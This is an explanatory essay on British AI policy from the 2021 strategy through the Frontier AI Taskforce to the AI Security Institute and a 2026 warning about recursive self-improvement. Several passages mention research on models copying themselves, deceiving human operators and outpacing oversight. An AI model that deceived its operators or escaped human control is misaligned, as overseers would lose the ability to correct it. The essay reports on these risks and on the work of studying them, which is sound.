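The consultation ran for twelve weeks and drew 409 written responses, or 359 without blanks and duplicates. Of these, 132 came from companies, trade associations and unions, and 28 from charities and campaign groups. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the approach, according to Donelan. Half of those who answered the question thought the approach struck the right balance between innovation and risk, while some thought it put growth ahead of safety. Only "a few" respondents raised existential risk, which on the government's scale means fewer than one in ten.

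Many respondents doubted that the principles could work without legal backing. Most favoured the duty on regulators, and around a third wanted further targeted legislation, such as stronger powers to investigate. Some regulators had already told ministers that they lacked the legal basis even to consider the principles. Most respondents also thought that people harmed by AI had no adequate route to redress, and the white paper had acknowledged that it would create no new routes.

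The UK government replied that a voluntary system offered "critical adaptability" while the framework was still taking shape. It said it would review gaps in regulators' powers, and it asked some regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. This is a reasonable case for waiting, but it doesn't answer the legal objection. Flexibility doesn't help a regulator that lacks the power to act on a principle, and a duty to consider the principle wouldn't give it that power.

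The government's own research for the white paper had identified potential gaps in many regulators' capacity, from technical knowledge of AI to the ability to work with one another. A majority of consultation respondents supported a shared pool of experts, but the government chose a £10 million fund instead because regulators had asked for tools suited to their own fields and wanted to protect their independence. The sum is small, about £435,000 each if divided equally among just the 23 regulators that answered the consultation.

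The most serious objection was that rules about the use of AI suit general-purpose models badly, because one model may have thousands of uses and its developer controls few of them. The UK government gave the hypothetical example of an accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British software company. The tool runs on a foreign foundation model that its developer trained on biased employment data, and it unfairly rejects a qualified applicant. Under equality law, the applicant can probably pursue only the accountancy firm, which knew least about the fault and was least able to prevent it. The developer could have fixed the fault for every customer at once but may escape liability.

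The government largely gave way on this point. It wrote that its approach "may miss significant risks posed by highly capable general-purpose systems" and leave their developers unaccountable. It expected every country to want binding rules for these developers eventually, and it began to set out what British rules might contain, including duties on transparency, risk management and corporate governance. But it would legislate only if both voluntary commitments and existing powers proved insufficient and it was confident that new rules would reduce the risk without unduly holding back innovation and competition.

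The concession is important for AGI because the strategy had promised protection from unsafe future versions of AI itself, and a system that regulates how AI is used is poorly placed to provide it. A model may be dangerous while its developer is still training or testing it, before it has any customers or any sector's regulator has a reason to look at it. In February 2024, nearly two and a half years after the strategy, British policy still relied on developers' voluntary cooperation to deal with that risk. The same response did define AGI, which the strategy had not done, as a theoretical AI that would match or exceed people "across most economically valuable work".

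## How did the Frontier AI Taskforce come about, and what does it owe to the strategy?

The UK government announced a taskforce on foundation models on 13 March 2023 in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of foreign and security policy. Ministers pointed to the launch of ChatGPT and to Google's announcement of a rival chatbot, Bard. They wanted experts from government and industry to "advance UK sovereign capability" in such models, meaning capability that Britain controls itself. Ministers did not give the taskforce any work on safety in that passage. The taskforce still had no budget or chair when they published the white paper on 29 March.

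The UK government announced the funding on 24 April. According to its *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the Foundation Model Taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for the models and on procurement for public services, and would start its first pilots within six months. Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister, and Michelle Donelan modelled the team on the Covid Vaccine Taskforce and had it report directly to them. The announcement discussed safety mainly as a condition of adoption. Donelan argued that the public and businesses needed to trust these systems before they would use them confidently.

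By 18 June the emphasis had shifted towards safety research, which the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* called "a key focus" for the months before a global AI safety summit that Britain would host that autumn. Hogarth, the new chair, was a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on AI progress. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models. AI companies had promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models for research.

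On 7 September the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier" usually refers to the most capable models of the day. Ministers told Parliament that the team was renamed to acknowledge its role in evaluation, according to Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings.

### Staff, advisers and access

In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), Hogarth added up the years his researchers had spent working on frontier AI. When he arrived in June, the science department employed one such researcher, with three years' experience. Eleven weeks later the total was over 50 years, and the Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023) put it at 150 years by 30 October. Hogarth called recruitment his hardest challenge because companies paid so much more. The totals show how fast he could recruit but don't measure what the researchers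 had found.

The taskforce had eleven partner organisations by then. ARC Evals tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help, Apollo Research studied deceptive behaviour, and Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and three senior national security officials. One of the three was Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, which had dismissed human-like machines as science fiction two years earlier.

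Official accounts of access to the models differ slightly. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said on 26 October that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access". Four days later, Hogarth wrote only that the taskforce had been working with the companies to secure such access.

In the same speech, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute. The government launched it a week later, at the end of the Bletchley Park summit, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described this as putting the taskforce "on a permanent footing". According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would test advanced models, carry out safety research and share what it learned. It would not regulate, certify any system as safe or decide whether a company could release one.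 It would receive the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money.

The institute took over the safety work, while the department kept the tasks of strengthening British AI and finding uses for it in public services. Those tasks were close to the taskforce's original purposes. In April, ministers had described the £100 million as money for infrastructure and procurement, but in October Sunak called it more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided.

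### The case for continuity

Judging by Hogarth's reports, the taskforce did much of the work promised in the 2021 strategy. The government had committed to evaluating its technical expertise, monitoring AI progress more closely, improving research infrastructure, and working with national security bodies and leading researchers on catastrophic risks. The taskforce hired technical experts, built tests for the latest models and put researchers and security officials on the same board. Some of its staff came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, founded by Stuart Russell, the main authority behind the strategy's passages on AGI.

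The language is also similar. In her foreword to the institute's founding paper, Donelan wrote that the government was choosing to be "proactive in defining the trajectory" of AI, which is close to the 2021 aim of actively directing it. She also quoted the mathematician I. J. Good's remark that it is sometimes worthwhile "to take science fiction seriously". The strategy contained a similar plea about AGI. Because the government had stated in 2021 that it took the risk of AGI seriously, an official who wanted to work on it in 2023 did not have to argue that the subject was respectable.

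Two links between the strategy and the taskforce are more than similarities. One is computing power, starting with the review that the strategy promised and continuing with the £900 million announced in March 2023. The taskforce then helped the department and the University of Bristol launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that it planned to use for its own safety research. Each step is documented, but none depended on the strategy's passages about AGI.

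The other link is the AI Council, the advisory committee that had gathered evidence for the strategy. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the council asked ministers in a memo for rapid action to build national capability in large language models. The AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), a briefing from April, welcomed the taskforce and described the council's own roadmap and the National AI Strategy as "a framework for progress". Wendy Hall, who had worked on the strategy, helped to write the briefing. The first of the seven functions it proposed was a "proving ground" for testing what models could do before they were deployed, which resembles what the taskforce became.

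The council, which had shaped the strategy, asked for something like the taskforce three months before ministers announced it, and cited the strategy in support. This is the best evidence of continuity, but it doesn't show that the request persuaded anyone. The request also had little to do with AGI. The council mainly worried that a few large companies would build the technology and leave Britain behind, and it wrote that foundation models "do not display the type of intelligence expected from humans".

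### The case for a break

The people who set up the taskforce and the institute gave other reasons. The March announcement cited ChatGPT and Bard. Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

ChatGPT explains why ministers wanted a taskforce, but later events seem to explain why they turned it towards safety. OpenAI released its more powerful GPT-4 on 14 March, the day after the first announcement. Later that month an open letter called for a six-month pause in training stronger systems, and at the end of May hundreds of experts signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The government appointed Hogarth less than three weeks later. In October Sunak quoted the experts' statement but did not mention the 2021 strategy. He said that when the technology's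 biggest developers gave such warnings themselves, leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act".

Sunak's involvement also mattered. Hogarth said the taskforce's mission was "given to us by the Prime Minister", and its director, Ollie Ilott, had run Sunak's domestic private office. Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's new research funding agency, advised on setting up the taskforce, then became vice-chair of its board and one of Sunak's representatives for the summit. None of the three appears to have contributed to the strategy.

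The staffing figures make it unlikely that the Taskforce grew out of work begun under the strategy. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the only frontier AI researcher Hogarth found in the department in June, had interrupted his doctorate to join that April. The department therefore seems to have employed no frontier AI researcher until nineteen months after the strategy promised to examine the government's technical expertise. Hogarth described "a standing start", which suggests that no team had been following AGI since 2021.

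The main documents refer to the strategy as follows.

| Document | Reason for the taskforce or institute | Reference to the 2021 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, Integrated Review Refresh, March 2023 | ChatGPT and Bard | A clause noting that an AI strategy exists |
| UK government, funding announcement, April 2023 | Growth, public services and national capability | None; cites the white paper |
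| AI Council, briefing, April 2023 | Rapid progress in language models | Cited as a framework for further policy |
| UK government, Hogarth's appointment, June 2023 | Safety research before the summit | A passing mention of "the government's AI strategy" |
| Frontier AI Taskforce, progress reports, September and October 2023 | The Prime Minister's mission to evaluate frontier risks | None |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, founding paper, November 2023 | Unexpectedly rapid progress, beginning with ChatGPT | None; cites the white paper |

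The strategy is therefore a documented part of the taskforce's background, through computing and the AI Council. Its statement on AGI has no documented link to the taskforce's later work on safety. Officials may have had the 2021 wording in mind, but nobody involved seems to have said so in public.

### Speculative risks and narrow advice

The turn towards safety drew some criticism in the House of Lords. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that its members questioned Hogarth on 12 September alongside Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who had led the AI Council's work on foundation models. In February 2024 the committee concluded that the government had come to take too narrow a view of AI safety. It considered fears for humanity's survival exaggerated, and wanted more attention to the technology's opportunities and near-term risks.

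The change of advisers gave this criticism some support. The UK government let the AI Council end in 2023 as its members' terms expired, while crediting it with a "key role" in the strategy and the white paper. The Tony Blair Institute's *New national purpose* had recommended dissolving the council, strengthening the taskforce and creating a national laboratory for safe AI. Something close to all three happened, although that doesn't prove the think tank influenced the government. The council's membership had been broader than that of the taskforce's first board. Apart from researchers, security officials and Clifford, the board had one member, the doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard, who could speak for the people who would use AI or live with its effects. The department did promise to replace the council with a wider group of expert advisers.

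Sunak answered the charge of speculation by arguing that uncertainty was no excuse for inaction. He acknowledged that some experts thought humanity would never lose control of AI, and told the public not to lose sleep over the risk. But he argued that the government had to understand it because the consequences would be so serious, and at that point only the companies that built the models were testing them. Donelan added that the institute would make the discussion less "speculative and philosophical" and more scientific.

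The government could answer the charge of narrowness by pointing to the institute's programme. One of its four areas of testing was the effect of AI on society, including bias, privacy and discrimination, and the taskforce had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in such harms. This was a good answer in 2023, but it no longer held after February 2025, when ministers renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

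Donelan's answer has held up better. Tests of today's models can reveal abilities that would make losing control more likely, even though they cannot prove what a future system will do. The founding paper listed several such abilities, including deceiving human operators and using AI "to create more powerful systems". The last of these could have seemed speculative in 2023, but three years later it was the subject of an urgent letter to the Prime Minister.

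### From safety to security

The AI Safety Institute grew quickly after Bletchley. In its third progress report, early in 2024, it announced that it had begun testing advanced models for harmful capabilities before their release. By May it had over 30 technical researchers. The Labour government that took office that July kept the institute, which was renamed in 2025 to reflect its focus on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

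In January 2025 ministers had also adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Clifford wrote. It deals mainly with computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in the economy and public services, so it overlaps with much of the investment and adoption pillars of the 2021 strategy. No minister seems to have formally withdrawn the ten-year strategy, which runs until 2031. In practice the Action Plan replaced it as the government's programme for growth through AI, but did not revoke the position on AGI.

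Ministers restated that position in answers to Parliament between November 2025 and January 2026, saying that the possibility of AGI "must be taken seriously". This is the weaker of the strategy's two wordings, since it refers to AGI's possibility and not its risk. In a Lords debate on 8 January, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), the minister said the government was acting to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable" and credited its predecessor. The economic ambition of 2021 lasted too. *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* (Kendall, 2026), her first on AI as Technology Secretary, described "a race for the future" that Britain had to win.

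### Burnham's "tipping point"

The strongest official statement so far came on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) identifies the danger he had in mind as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Burnham said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" after which people might neither understand nor control the results.

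The recorded cause was a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent Burnham the day before, parts of which he read to the committee. The institute's leaders told him that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reported their view, which they called highly uncertain, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only once it was under way. This warning is uncomfortable because the institute's founding mission was to "minimise surprise". *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) offers a further source for the Prime Minister's principles. Liam Byrne, who had asked him about AI, wrote that many of them were in a report that Byrne's committee had published that month.

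Burnham wants other countries to agree on four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI built for good purposes and kept away from people who would misuse it. The first requires that "AI does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This describes alignment and oversight in everyday words, and more clearly than the strategy does, which never explained what "non-aligned" meant.

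Burnham described the risk as close, whereas the strategy had placed it in the long term, the white paper had called it improbable, and Sunak had reserved it for "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He also named a process rather than a type of machine, which is more useful to officials because they can try to measure how much of a laboratory's work AI does but would struggle to agree on whether a given system counts as AGI. He asked companies to be open, to report incidents quickly and to let the institute evaluate their models, whereas the strategy had contained no requests of companies.

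Burnham is relying mainly on diplomacy. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he hopes to use that role to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. At the United Nations in September he called for "a single set of global principles and standards", but hours earlier President Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. At home Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, though the announcement does not give a separate figure for testing.

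### The law in late 2026

Britain still has no general law on AI. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found ministers struggling to agree on how far any rules should go and which risks they should address. The bill that Burnham promised to pass in November concerns cyber security. It would cover data centres and make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it would not regulate how companies develop AI.

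Two parliamentary committees have asked for more. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the existing law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates regulation. It also objected that developers could pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, a problem the government had acknowledged in 2024. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the report Byrne had in mind, identifies ten gaps in the law. Developers have no general duty to report incidents, and the government has no statutory power to access their models. The AI Security Institute therefore depends on the companies' consent, as the taskforce did when they first promised it access in June 2023.
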